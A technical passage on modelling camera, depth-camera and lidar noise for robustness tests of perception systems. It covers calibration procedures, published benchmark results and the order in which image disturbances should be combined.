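Suppose the example camera has η = 50%, K = 0.4, B = 100, σ = 3 electrons and a 12-bit output from 0 to 4,095. A pixel that receives 2,000 photons collects about 1,000 electrons and reads about 500 DN. The output clips at just under 10,000 electrons.

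For a Poisson count the variance equals the mean, and the variances of independent errors add up. With S electrons of signal, the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

SNR = S / √(S + σ²)

At 1,000 electrons, the SNR is 1,000 / √1,009, or about 31. At 10 electrons, it is 10 / √19, or about 2.3. Without read noise, these values would be 31.6 and 3.2, so read noise barely matters in good light but reduces the SNR by over a quarter in low light. Rounding adds a variance of 1/12 DN², equivalent to an error of 0.7 electrons on this camera, and changes neither result much.

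The gain K doesn't appear in the formula because the amplifier multiplies signal and shot noise alike. The grain that photographers associate with high gain comes from having few electrons. Read noise, however, doesn't scale in proportion to gain. Maeda, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *HDR-Polar1K*, calibrated a Sony machine-vision sensor and found a typical read noise of 0.8 DN at the lowest gain and 7.5 DN at a gain 16 times higher. If all the noise came before the amplifier, the second figure would be nearly 13 DN. Measured in electrons, read noise fell by about 40%, probably because part of it enters after the amplifier. A noise model therefore needs separate parameters for each gain setting.

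Most software uses a shorter version. It subtracts the black level, scales the raw value so that x runs from 0 to 1, and adds Gaussian noise with variance

a · x + b

The a term is shot noise, and b combines read noise and rounding. For the example camera, a is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and b is 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. At 1,000 electrons the Gaussian is nearly indistinguishable from the full model. At 10 electrons the real distribution is skewed to the right, and pixels three standard deviations above the mean are roughly one and a half times as common as the Gaussian predicts. Drawing from the Poisson distribution instead is better when stray bright pixels in dark scenes matter, and it takes one extra line of code.

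### What the two-parameter model leaves out

Pixels differ from one another in ways that stay fixed from frame to frame. EMVA separates these differences into variation in the dark signal and variation in sensitivity, which typically has a spread of 0.3 to 1.0%. Even this small spread can matter in bright light, because shot noise shrinks relative to the signal as the light increases, while the sensitivity variation does not.

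| Electrons | SNR, shot noise only | With read noise | With 1% sensitivity variation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 30.0 |
| 9,000 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 68.8 |

Whether a model of a modern sensor needs a fixed pattern can depend on the light. A dark pattern of half an electron disappears in daylight but can matter once software brightens the frame a hundredfold. Researchers who disagree about the pattern can therefore hold compatible positions. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025) calibrated four consumer cameras in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC* and found it irrelevant, while Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, consider it particularly harmful to pictures taken in low light.

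Some pixels perform much worse than the rest. In an invented example, dark current is 20 electrons a second at 40 °C and doubles every 8 degrees. At 64 °C, a normal pixel gains a negligible 1.6 electrons in a 10-millisecond exposure. A hot pixel with a hundred times the dark current gains 160 and shows up as a bright dot in a dark corridor. Doubling at a fixed interval is a simplification, and EMVA dropped that formula from the 2021 release because many modern sensors don't follow it. The model also needs a list of positions for dead pixels, which hardly respond to light. EMVA does not define when a pixel counts as defective, because applications differ in how many odd pixels, if any, they tolerate.

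These differences have to stay the same from frame to frame in a simulation of one camera, just as dirt on the lens does. For a fleet of robots, the analyst can draw a new pattern for each simulated camera. Maeda and colleagues do something similar when they train a network. They measure five parameters for every real pixel, then build each virtual sensor by picking pixels at random from these, so that the network can't memorise one camera's defects.

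Row noise shifts every pixel in a row by the same amount and changes with each frame. It can matter even when it is much smaller than the read noise, because it doesn't average out along the row. On the example camera, 3 electrons of independent read noise average out to 0.08 electrons over a row of 1,280 pixels, so row noise of 0.3 electrons dominates the row averages and appears as faint stripes. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) measures row noise from the average of each row. On the sensor that Maeda and colleagues tested, rows shifted in pairs, and noise shared by whole columns was negligible.

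The 2020 paper also found that a long-tailed distribution fits read noise much better than a Gaussian, which produces too few extreme pixels even when its variance is correct. Its follow-up, *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021), adds that read noise in very dark images has a non-zero mean that differs between colours.

Mohammadi and colleagues trace such colour shifts largely to errors in the black level, which drifts with exposure time and temperature while the camera's metadata gives a fixed value. If the example camera's metadata is off by 1 DN and software brightens a dark frame by a factor of 100, black comes out at 2.5% of full light, which sRGB encodes as level 44. If the white balance also doubles red and blue, those channels reach 63 and the shadows turn purple. A simulation can model this error by drawing one random offset per frame and adding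 it to every pixel.

Clipping at black causes a similar shift. If a camera sets all values below the black level to zero, an unlit pixel with 3 electrons of read noise averages 1.2 electrons instead of zero, because only the positive errors remain. The simulator should therefore add noise before clipping.

### Calibrating with dark and flat frames

Shot noise variance is proportional to the signal, so a plot of variance against mean is a straight line whose slope is the gain. The EMVA 1288 procedure, the photon transfer method, is based on this relationship.

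1. Fix the gain, switch off automatic exposure, denoising and sharpening, and wait until the camera's temperature is stable. Raise the black level until fewer than about 0.5% of the pixels in a dark frame read zero.
2. Cover the camera and record two dark frames at every exposure time in the test.
3. Remove the lens, light the sensor evenly (EMVA recommends a variation of at most 3%) and record two flat frames at each of at least 50 light levels, from dark to saturation.
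4. For each pair, average all the pixels to get the mean. Then subtract one frame from the other, square the differences, and take half their average as the variance. The subtraction cancels the fixed pattern. If the overall brightness of the two frames differs slightly, subtract half the squared difference of their means as well.
5. Subtract the dark mean, plot variance against mean, and fit a line to the points up to 70% of saturation. The slope is K.
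6. Calculate the read noise from the variance of the dark frames with the shortest exposure: subtract 1/12 for rounding, take the square root and divide by K.
7. Do this separately for each colour channel, and repeat everything at each gain setting.

For the example camera, a flat frame 400 DN above the dark level would have a variance of about 161.5 DN², and one at 1,600 DN would have 641.5 DN². The slope is 480 / 1,200 = 0.4. The intercept of 1.5 DN² gives a read noise of √(1.5 − 1/12) / 0.4, or about 3 electrons. In practice, the intercept gives a poor estimate of read noise. With 230,400 pixels in one of the four colour positions, each variance has a statistical error of about 0.3%. At 641.5 DN², the error is about 1.9 DN², which is larger than the intercept, so the sixth step uses dark frames instead.

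Two frames per level are enough to estimate the slope, but a map of individual pixels needs many more. EMVA suggests averaging 100 to 500 frames. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026), a calibration for astronomy, used 170 flat frames for the variance plot, 300 frames for read noise and 50 for dark current. Its dark map showed a broad pattern, probably because nearby electronics heat the sensor unevenly, which a single temperature reading can't capture.

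Bhatt and Kaiser worked without a laboratory. They photographed a poster board on a shaded, north-facing wall on sunny days, kept only the most even area near the centre of the frame, and removed outliers before fitting the line. Their method seems adequate for a robustness test, although comparing sensors from different makers requires EMVA's controlled light source.

The fitted model should then be tested on real frames that were not used in the fit. Maeda and colleagues calibrated their sensor at gains from 0 to 48 decibels, exposures from 21 microseconds to 1 second and temperatures from about 32 to 78 °C. On separate recordings, the worst errors in the predicted variance were between 5 and 16% at gains up to 24 decibels. In dark frames at 48 decibels, the model underestimated the variance by up to 22%, which makes the simulated noise about 12% too weak. These errors are a good reason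 to vary a and b by about 20% in a test instead of treating them as exact. The calibration covered only one camera, so the range should be wider still to allow for differences between units.

Sometimes only a log of ordinary images is available. Software can estimate a and b from patches that look flat, but texture, clipped pixels and defects in those patches cause errors. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RPG-VST*, used such estimates to prepare 320 blocks of smartphone raw images for a denoiser. With an ordinary least-squares fit, 44 blocks came out over 1 decibel worse than with no noise model. A fit that gives outlying patches less weight, with the ordinary fit as a fallback, reduced this to 7. On 240 very dark images, the number fell only from 72 to 58, because read noise obscures the pattern the fit depends on. When the camera is available, it is better to record dark frames with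 the lens cap on.

The EMVA decided in autumn 2024 to turn EMVA 1288 into an international standard, according to Wiley Industry News' *Transformation of EMVA 1288 into ISO 24942* (2025), and ISO (2026) lists the text at the committee-draft stage as of April 2026. The linear method above only applies to cameras that do not process the raw data. *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* reports that it no longer suits a growing number of cameras, and the 2021 release of EMVA 1288 includes a second, more general method for these.

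### Raw files that the camera has already smoothed

Many researchers skip calibration and read a and b from the image file. DNG, Adobe's open format for raw images, has a metadata field for them. Bhatt and Kaiser compared these values with their own calibration for two Sony cameras and the main and telephoto cameras of an iPhone 11 Pro. The metadata and calibration agreed well for the Sonys. For the iPhone, the shot-noise term levelled off at high gain, which is physically impossible because a higher gain must increase it.

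Their own calibration produced the same plateau. They then photographed textured scenes at the same settings and found strong noise that was missing from the flat frames. The phone was smoothing uniform areas before it saved the raw file, and their app couldn't turn this off. The straight-line fit didn't reveal the smoothing, since it explained 99.95% of the variation at the iPhone's highest gain setting. A camera that smooths flat surfaces can pass the standard test and still have the wrong slope, so every calibration of a phone or other heavily processed camera should include the comparison with a textured scene.

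To correct the model, Bhatt and Kaiser measured noise in textured images at two middle gain settings and extrapolated the shot-noise term with a power law. For the iPhone, they replaced the Gaussian read noise with randomly chosen real dark frames. The resulting dataset, SNIC, has 6,602 images of 30 scenes.

The realism test used NAFNet, a denoising network that had not been trained on images from these cameras. If the simulated noise is realistic, NAFNet should restore simulated and real noisy images equally well. The difference in restored image quality, in decibels, measures how far the simulated noise is from real noise.

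| Camera | Gap with metadata values | Gap with SNIC | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro, main | 5.33 | 1.89 | 64% |
| iPhone 11 Pro, telephoto | 3.73 | 1.73 | 54% |
| Sony RX100 IV | 0.36 | 0.29 | 19% |
| Sony A7R III | 1.36 | 1.31 | 4% |

The 54 to 64% reduction therefore applies to the iPhone cameras, where the metadata was badly wrong. Careful calibration brought almost no improvement for the Sony cameras. The test images were also the ones Bhatt and Kaiser had used for tuning, which probably makes their model look somewhat better than it is.

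In all four cases the simulated images were easier to restore than the real ones. A gap of 1.89 decibels means about 1.5 times as much squared error on real noise. Some of this extra error may come from the real photographs, since any movement between the clean and noisy shots counts as an error. But if the rest comes from noise that the noise model omits, a perception model tested on simulated frames will look a little more robust than it is.

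### Noise in the finished picture

Benchmarks often add Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel of a finished image. Sánchez-Beeckman and Buades (2026), in *Learned Nonlocal Feature Matching and Filtering for RAW Image Denoising*, note that real camera noise differs substantially from this model, and each processing step increases the difference.

Demosaicing comes first and, in its simplest form, fills in each missing green value with the average of its four green neighbours. This average has half the noise of a measured pixel, and its noise has a correlation of 0.5 with that of each neighbour. The green channel therefore alternates between noisier pixels and less noisy ones. White balance then multiplies the red and blue values, often by different factors, which scales their noise by the same factors.

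The tone curve changes noise strength according to brightness. The table gives the example camera's noise in sRGB levels, leaving out demosaicing and white balance. In the dark frame, full white corresponds to only 100 electrons, and the camera has brightened the image a hundredfold.

| Light at the pixel | Noise in a well-lit frame | Noise in a brightened dark frame |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of full white | 1.2 levels | 13 levels |
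| 10% | 1.4 levels | 19 levels |
| 1% | 1.7 levels | 26 levels |

In good light, assuming equal noise at all brightness levels is a better approximation than is often thought. The raw noise is seven times as strong at 50% brightness as at 1%, but the tone curve compresses bright values and nearly evens this out. In the dark frame, the shadows are twice as noisy as the bright areas. Over a third of the pixels at 1% would also fall below zero and clip to black, which makes the noise distribution there lopsided.

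Denoising removes most of the grain from plain surfaces, along with faint texture that the software can't distinguish from noise. It leaves soft blotches, which can look more like real objects than grain does. JPEG compression then divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block coarsely, which can leave visible block edges.

Resizing reduces correlated noise less than independent noise. If software shrinks the frame to a quarter of its width and height by averaging, each new pixel combines 16 old ones, and independent noise drops to a quarter. Row noise drops only to a half, because the 16 pixels come from four rows. A network that works on small images therefore receives proportionally more striping than the full frame contains, and a test with independent Gaussian noise doesn't include any striping.

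Adding the noise to a raw or reconstructed raw image avoids these problems, but it requires a copy of the camera's processing. If that processing is secret, an analyst can record many finished frames of a motionless scene, subtract their average from each frame, and measure how strong the remaining noise is at each brightness, how it correlates between neighbouring pixels and whether it contains stripes. The scene should contain texture as well as plain surfaces, for the reason given in the iPhone example.

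### Finding people in the dark

In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) applied a calibrated noise model to a perception task relevant to self-driving cars. They tested a detector trained on raw images from AODRaw, a dataset of difficult scenes, and measured the light on each person as the average number of electrons per pixel inside their bounding box.

On real images, darkness appeared to make no difference to the detector. Its mAP stayed between 0.28 and 0.35 across the ten bands into which people were sorted by light level. However, the darkest band, from 3 to 34 electrons, was too broad to show where performance starts to fall, and the people in different bands also differed in size and setting.

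Pais and colleagues took the images of the 500 most brightly lit people and darkened them step by step. At each step they thinned out the electrons, so that the shot noise fitted the new light level, and converted the result back to raw values. Multiplying every pixel by 0.01 would leave too little noise. On the example camera, it turns 1,000 electrons into 10 but shrinks the noise to 0.3 electrons, whereas a real exposure at that level has 4.4. The SNR therefore stays at 31 when it should be 2.3. In one version they left the gain alone, and in the other they raised it to compensate for the lost light, as automatic exposure would.

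| Average electrons per pixel | mAP, gain unchanged | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 6,969 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Most of the collapse in the middle column occurs because the detector had learned to rely on raw values of a certain size, not because of noise. Both versions have the same few electrons and the gain only multiplies the values, yet at 11 electrons the gain determines whether the detector mostly works or mostly fails. Noise itself reduced mAP by about a third at the darkest levels.

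Liu and colleagues found the opposite in their robot-arm experiment. The model π0.5 coped well with darkened frames but failed when noise and brightening were added. The two studies differ in task, image format and noise level, so neither result transfers to a new system. An analyst should test darkening with and without the gain correction, because the two tests expose different faults.

Pais and colleagues also compared their synthetic images with real low-light images. They paired people in normal light with people of similar size in the real low-light images, darkened the first group to match the second, and matched the gain. Over three runs of 500 pairs each, the mAP was 0.30 on the real images and 0.31 on the synthetic ones, a difference within the spread between runs. Simple multiplication gave 0.33 with the same gain correction and 0.26 without it. Matching the black level and read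 noise as well made no difference.

When the test required predicted boxes to fit very closely, the synthetic images scored slightly higher than the real ones. The researchers suggest that annotators may have drawn boxes less accurately on the real dark images. This is plausible because the synthetic images keep the labels from their daylight originals.

The agreement is encouraging but not a strong test of the noise model, because leaving the noise out changed the mAP by only 0.02. Few people in the real images appeared dark enough for noise to determine whether they were detected, since only about a tenth of correct detections fell in the band below 34 electrons. The synthetic results at 3 or 5 electrons therefore depend on the physics of the model, with almost no real photographs to confirm them.

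## Modelling errors in depth cameras and lidar

Depth cameras and lidars output distances, which a robot uses to decide where it can drive and what it can grasp. The noise described in the last section still affects the light they collect, but its effect on the distance depends on how the sensor works.

### Four ways to measure distance

A stereo camera calculates distance from the disparity, the difference between a point's positions in the images from its two lenses. Plain walls have few features to match between the images, so many stereo cameras also project an infrared pattern.

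A structured-light camera has a projector in place of a stereo camera's second lens. The first Kinect, which Khoshelham and Oude Elberink (2012) analysed in *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor Mapping Applications*, projects a fixed pattern of speckles. It compares their positions with those in a stored image of the pattern on a flat surface at a known distance.

A time-of-flight camera usually emits infrared light that flickers millions of times a second, and works out distance from how far the returning flicker lags behind. The measured lag starts again from zero after a full cycle, so at 20 million cycles a second an object 8 metres away gives the same reading as one at 0.5 metres.

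A lidar sends out narrow laser pulses and times their return. A timing error of 0.13 nanoseconds shifts a point by 2 centimetres. A common type of lidar spins a column of lasers, each of which traces a ring around the vehicle.

### Why stereo error grows with the square of distance

For a stereo pair with focal length f in pixels, a baseline B between the lenses and disparity d, the distance is

z = f · B / d

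The derivative with respect to d has magnitude f · B / d². Substituting d = f · B / z gives the error in distance that a small disparity error ε_d causes:

ε_z = z² / (f · B) · ε_d

*Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) derives this formula and gives ε_d as about 0.1 pixels for cameras without a projector. If two of the example cameras sit 10 centimetres apart, f · B = 80.

| Distance (m) | Disparity (pixels) | Error for 0.1 pixels (cm) | Cubic error, matched at 2 m (cm) |
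|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 12.5 | 62.5 |

The last column applies to cameras that depend on their own projector. *Cubic Range Error Model for Stereo Vision with Illuminators* (Huber, Hinzmann and colleagues, 2018) derived a cubic law for these cameras and confirmed it on a commercial sensor. Their disparity error grows with distance because the projected light weakens. The RealSense paper treats the disparity error as roughly constant until noise overwhelms the projected pattern, so the square law may fit such a camera at short range and the cubic law further out.

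Khoshelham and Oude Elberink pointed a Kinect at a door from 0.5 to 5 metres away. The random error grew quadratically with distance, from a few millimetres to about 4 centimetres. The Kinect also rounds disparity to whole steps, which at 5 metres are 7 centimetres apart in depth, so the flat door appeared as several layers of points. A simulation should therefore add noise to the disparity, round the result and then convert it to depth, because Gaussian noise added directly to the depth would obscure the layers.

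Depth cameras differ too much for one set of error values to fit them all. Rustler, Volprecht and Hoffmann (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications*, recorded 30 frames of a flat surface at each of 13 distances. At 4 metres, the RealSense D455 had a standard deviation of 12 centimetres, while the ZED 2 stayed under 1.5 centimetres. Some faults may not appear in tests on flat targets. At the same distance, the OAK-D Pro measured the direction of a flat surface to within 6 degrees, but it was off by nearly 60 degrees on a plastic doll because it groups points into layers.

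Some depth errors persist from frame to frame. *Why Having 10,000 Parameters in Your Camera Model is Better Than Twelve* (2019) calculates that a calibration error of 0.05 pixels shifts depth by about 0.6 centimetres at 2 metres on a small commercial stereo camera. Averaging many frames doesn't remove this shift. Depth readings also change with temperature. According to *Suitability of the Kinect Sensor and Leap Motion Controller*, readings from the second Kinect, a time-of-flight camera, drifted by 20 millimetres over 16 minutes of use. An object's brightness also affects time-of-flight readings. *Noise characteristics of 3D time-of-flight cameras* (2007) found that dark objects appear too near or too far depending on their distance, so a flat chessboard can come out uneven.

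### A model for each disturbance

The most carefully checked lidar error model comes from Gómez-Espinosa, Torres-Moreno and Blanco-Claraco (2026), who built the simulated benchmark *MVSim-LIO*. They set most of the model's parameter ranges from two real sensors and compared the result with three more. The first four rows of the table simplify or extend their model, and the last two give common approximations.

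| Disturbance | Simple model for a return at range r |
|---|---|
| Range noise | Add a normal error with standard deviation √(σ₀² + (k · r)²) |
| Missing returns | Delete the return with a probability that depends on the material |
| False points at edges | Mix the ranges of the near and far surfaces inside the beam |
| Limited range | Delete the return if r > R · √(cos θ) |
| Crosstalk from other lidars | Replace a small share of ranges with random ones |
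| Rain, fog and dust | Multiply the returning power by exp(−2αr), and add false points close to the sensor |

For one sensor, the fitted noise values were σ₀ = 6.8 millimetres and k = 0.00114, which give an error of 1.3 centimetres at 10 metres, about a tenth of the stereo pair's. Each laser's direction is also slightly off, and an angular error of 0.04 degrees moves a point 50 metres away by 3.5 centimetres. *NM-LIO* (2026) models uncertainty in both range and direction. Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues assume that each ring has an angular error that stays fixed throughout a recording.

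False points appear at edges because the lidar beam widens with distance. A beam that spreads by 0.28 degrees is 10 centimetres wide at 20 metres, so it can hit both a pole and the wall behind it, and the lidar may report a point in the empty space between them. While the two real sensors stood still, 52% of edge pixels on one and 56% on the other never produced a false point, while others produced them repeatedly. When false points were drawn at random instead, only 2 to 4% of edge pixels never produced one. A random model therefore spreads false points over nearly every edge pixel, which can make them too easy to remove with a filter that compares frames.

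Random mixing is still useful when speed matters. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) gives each edge pixel a 5% chance of disappearing and a 20% chance of moving towards the background. It trains a walking robot with this model and checks the result with a more faithful one.

A sensor model also needs a realistic spatial pattern of missing returns. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) recommends random dropouts, but *NIDAR* (2026) separates these from losses caused by materials such as glass, and *DRUM* (2026) notes that gaps often occur around car windows. Randomly deleting a fifth of all points leaves every door visible to a robot, but losing every point on one glass door makes that door look like an open passage.

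In the formula for limited range, R is the greatest distance at which the lidar can detect a surface that faces it, and θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface. With R = 110 metres, a lidar 1.8 metres above a flat road cannot detect the road surface beyond about 28 metres. Fog also shortens the range because it weakens the pulse on the way out and on the way back. With an attenuation coefficient α of 0.01 per metre, the range for a facing wall falls from 110 metres to about 60. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes methods that add physically simulated fog and snow to clean scans and retrain detectors on the modified scans.

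### How movement bends a lidar sweep

A full lidar sweep typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, according to *Correcting Motion Distortion for LIDAR HD-Map Localization* (2023). A vehicle at 20 m/s moves 2 metres during a 0.1-second sweep, so the first and last points are measured from positions 2 metres apart. If software treats the points as simultaneous, straight walls appear bent and objects appear shifted, much as they do in rolling-shutter images.

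Most systems correct it with the time stamp of each point. If T(t) is the sensor's position and orientation at time t, a point p measured at that time moves to

p' = T(t_ref)⁻¹ · T(t) · p

where t_ref is a common reference time, such as the end of the sweep. The software only has an estimate of T, and errors in that estimate remain in the point cloud. A speed error of 0.5 m/s leaves 5 centimetres between the first and last points. An error of 1 degree a second in the turning rate leaves 3.5 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres. If the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² while the software assumes that it keeps its initial speed, the error reaches 4 centimetres by the end of the sweep. *Direct LiDAR-Inertial Odometry* (2022) reduces this last kind of error by allowing acceleration to change within a sweep.

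As with lens correction, an analyst should normally perturb the estimate and then apply the correction, instead of testing with the full 2 metres. *SMORE* (2024) points out that popular lidar datasets are already corrected for the vehicle's own movement, but almost none are corrected for the movement of other objects. If a car passing at a relative speed of 10 m/s fills 20 degrees of the view, the lidar scans it in 5.6 milliseconds, during which it moves only 6 centimetres. But if the sweep starts and ends on that car, parts of it appear twice, a metre apart.

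Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues simulated every drive with and without this distortion, then ran eight odometry configurations on the simulated data. Correcting the distortion removed most of its effect. Their full error model also made less difference than its complexity suggests. Compared with plain Gaussian range noise, it raised the position error by about a third for three methods and by at most 16% for the others, and it hardly changed the ranking.

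Most failures occurred in an open field and a tunnel, where few points constrain the movement. In the straight parts of the tunnel, 0.6% of the points supplied 95% of the information about movement along it. These points lay on surfaces such as the ends of lamps and the sides of niches. Odometry in such places probably depends more on which points are missing than on the exact noise in the rest.

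### Noisy video from colour and depth cameras

The 2025 benchmark by Xu and colleagues tests programs that track a camera and build a 3D model from colour and depth video. It has four classes of perturbation: changes to the camera's movement, 16 effects on the colour image, four on the depth image, and delays between the two streams. The software starts from 3D scans of eight real rooms and offices, perturbs the camera's path, renders video from the new path, corrupts the images and then shifts one stream in time. This produces 124 settings and 1,000 videos.

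The table gives the average position error in centimetres for four of the programs. "Failed" means an error of a metre or more.

| Program | Clean | Noisy depth | Missing depth patches | Four times the speed | 2.5 cm camera jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-SLAM | 0.46 | 3.8 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| CO-SLAM | 0.90 | 58 | 0.94 | 95 | 8.5 |
| SplaTAM-S | 0.45 | failed | 0.42 | failed | 9.8 |
| Nice-SLAM | 1.47 | failed | 1.54 | failed | failed |

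Depth noise, fast movement and jitter degraded the results most. Missing depth had little effect because the programs leave empty pixels out of their calculations, whereas wrong depth values bias the estimated position. GO-SLAM did worse with noisy depth than its version that takes no depth input. Most corruptions of the colour image affected tracking only mildly, and CO-SLAM's error never exceeded 1.25 centimetres under constant corruption. They affected the 3D models more. With shot noise in the colour images, Nice-SLAM still recovered the shape of the room but reproduced its colours poorly.

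The size of the depth effect depends on an unrealistic noise model, which adds Gaussian noise of equal strength at every distance. If the study's scale of 0.3 is in metres, the depth reading for a wall 1 metre away is typically off by 30 centimetres. At that distance, all four cameras that Rustler and colleagues tested had a standard deviation below half a centimetre. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) adds that real sensor noise is often correlated over time and depends on the surface.

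The jitter is also more severe than its angle suggests, because each frame gets a new random offset. At the study's assumed 20 frames a second, a 3-degree jitter produces typical turns of 85 degrees a second about each axis, often with sudden reversals. At that setting, every program failed except CO-SLAM, which had an error of 64 centimetres.

Xu and colleagues used the results to build CorrGS, a tracker that matches visual features before refining the camera's position. On videos sped up tenfold, its average error was 0.45 centimetres, compared with 10.9 centimetres for a version of SplaTAM with the same number of refinement steps. Poor tracking at high speed is therefore at least partly due to the programs rather than the data.

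### Lidar networks under eight corruptions

Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, tested networks that assign every lidar point a label such as road, car or person. They trained each network on clean scans, then corrupted the test scans with fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk, incomplete echoes and a change of sensor. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true labels, where 100 is perfect, and the score for each corruption is averaged over three severity levels.

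| Network and dataset | Clean | Fog | Snow | Motion blur | Crosstalk | Changed sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkowskiNet, nuScenes | 73.5 | 53.6 | 40.4 | 73.4 | 26.6 | 51.0 |
| FRNet, nuScenes | 75.1 | 71.2 | 66.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 41.3 |
| MinkowskiNet, SemanticKITTI | 64.3 | 55.9 | 53.3 | 32.9 | 58.3 | 46.1 |
| FRNet, SemanticKITTI | 66.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 54.9 | 43.9 | 51.1 |

MinkowskiNet groups points into small cubes, and FRNet projects them onto a flat image. On nuScenes, motion blur barely affects MinkowskiNet but crosstalk severely degrades its performance, while FRNet shows the opposite pattern. Abou Haidar and colleagues attribute MinkowskiNet's resistance to motion blur to its pooling of points within cubes. But the pattern reverses on SemanticKITTI, which was recorded with a 64-laser lidar instead of a 32-laser one, so pooling alone can't explain the result. Scores on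 one dataset are therefore not enough to choose a type of network.

### Which image methods carry over

Parameter ranges and random sampling work for distances much as they do for images. An analyst can measure range noise by scanning a wall, then draw a new error for every return. The analyst should draw ring offsets and the mounting angle only once per simulated sensor. *FlowCalib* found that detectors are sensitive to the mounting angle.

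A pixel-wise bound is harder to apply to lidar because a point cloud has no fixed grid. A lidar with 32 rings over 45 degrees and 1,024 directions per turn puts about 55 points on a person 10 metres away, and 3 or 4 at 40 metres. The number of points also depends on how the rings are spaced. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) notes that the driving simulator CARLA spaces the rings evenly, while real sensors pack them more closely near the horizon. The paper checks a simulation by plotting the number of points on an object against its distance, for the real and the simulated sensor.

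Storing a lidar sweep as a range image puts the measurements back on a grid, with one cell for each laser direction. Some lidars change their laser directions from scan to scan, so *LiDAR Signals for Robot Locomotion* (2026) records the sequence of directions from a real sensor and replays it in simulation. Cells without a return hold a special marker, which software must not treat as a distance. If the marker is −1, averaging it with a neighbouring cell that reads 12 metres creates a false obstacle at 5.5 metres.

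Networks can also come to depend on the grid. When trained on SemanticKITTI and tested on recordings made in Paris with a 32-laser sensor, FRNet scored 3.4 and MinkowskiNet scored 33.3. When trained on nuScenes, which uses the same sensor model as the Paris recordings, they scored 28.5 and 32.5.

Even on a grid, limiting how far each range can change doesn't account for points that disappear. Each point is either kept or deleted, and there are about 29 billion ways to delete 10 of the 55 points on that person. A worst-case analysis has to limit how many points can disappear, and preferably which ones, based on measurements of materials such as glass and black paint.

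## Combining perturbations within a frame and across a stream

A robot that turns in a dark corridor records distortion, blur and noise in the same frame, and the next frame is probably just as bad. Combining the models takes care because the order in which they are applied affects the result, and their parameters depend on one another, both within a frame and over time.

### The order within a frame

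For one frame, the combined model is

x' = R( P( N( M( L(x_t) ) ) ) )

The pipeline starts from sharp images x_t in linear light values. L applies the lens effects (warp, blur and shading), and M averages the resulting images over the exposure. N adds noise and clips saturated pixels, P applies colour processing and compression, and R resizes the image for the network.

Noise must be added after blur because it arises when the pixel collects and reads out electrons, and by then the lens and the movement have spread the light. Suppose a program adds the noise first and then applies an 8-pixel smear. Each output pixel averages eight independent errors, so the noise falls to 1/√8, or 35%, of its original level. On the example camera, a pixel with 40 electrons should have a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 5.7. The program produces an SNR of 16, which the real camera reaches only with nearly seven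 times as much light. In a real raw frame the grain is as fine in smeared areas as in sharp ones, but in the program's output it forms streaks along the direction of motion.

Adding noise at the full-frame level after downsizing can make it too strong, by up to a factor of four if software shrinks the frame to a quarter of its width and height.

Lens distortion (L) and motion blur (M) can be applied in either order if all rows share one exposure, because both only move and add light. Applying the blur first saves computation, since the program warps one averaged image instead of dozens of sharp ones. With a rolling shutter the order matters, because the lens determines which row a point lands on and therefore when the camera records it. With a k1 of -0.30 and a 20-millisecond readout, distortion moves a corner point 91 rows towards the middle, which changes its recording time by 2.5 milliseconds.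 At a rotation of 60 degrees a second, ignoring this change misplaces the point by 2 pixels.

In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Deep Vision for Real and Synthetic Data*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) built an early pipeline that applies colour fringes, blur, exposure, noise and colour shift, in that order. They adjusted the settings by hand to find realistic-looking ranges, then sampled from these at random to modify training images. A detector trained on 2,975 modified synthetic driving images scored 61.9 on real images, compared with 54.6 without the modification and 58.3 for a detector trained on all 21,000 unmodified images. With real training images, the gain was only 1 to 3 points. This is good evidence that varied camera effects help training. It provides little information about how often a real camera produces those combinations, because nobody measured the ranges and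 the pipeline blurs finished images instead of the light reaching the sensor.

The effects of several disturbances don't simply add up. On one indoor scene, Xu and colleagues added disturbances one after another and measured the position error of two tracking programs. GO-SLAM's error rose from 0.4 centimetres to 51 with snow and motion blur, and to 62 with Gaussian noise added. Adding JPEG compression lowered it to 36, which is more likely chance than a benefit of compression. SplaTAM-S's error stayed near 1 centimetre through all the colour effects, then jumped to 21 when depth noise was added. Xu and colleagues conclude that tests of single disturbances often reveal the same weaknesses as mixed ones. The SplaTAM-S results support this, since depth noise alone also made the program fail, but measuring the size of a combined error still requires a combined test.

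### Exposure ties blur to noise

Cutting the exposure from 10 ms to 2.5 ms reduces both the length of the motion blur and the light collected to a quarter. Because shot noise scales with the square root of the signal, the shot-noise-limited SNR halves.

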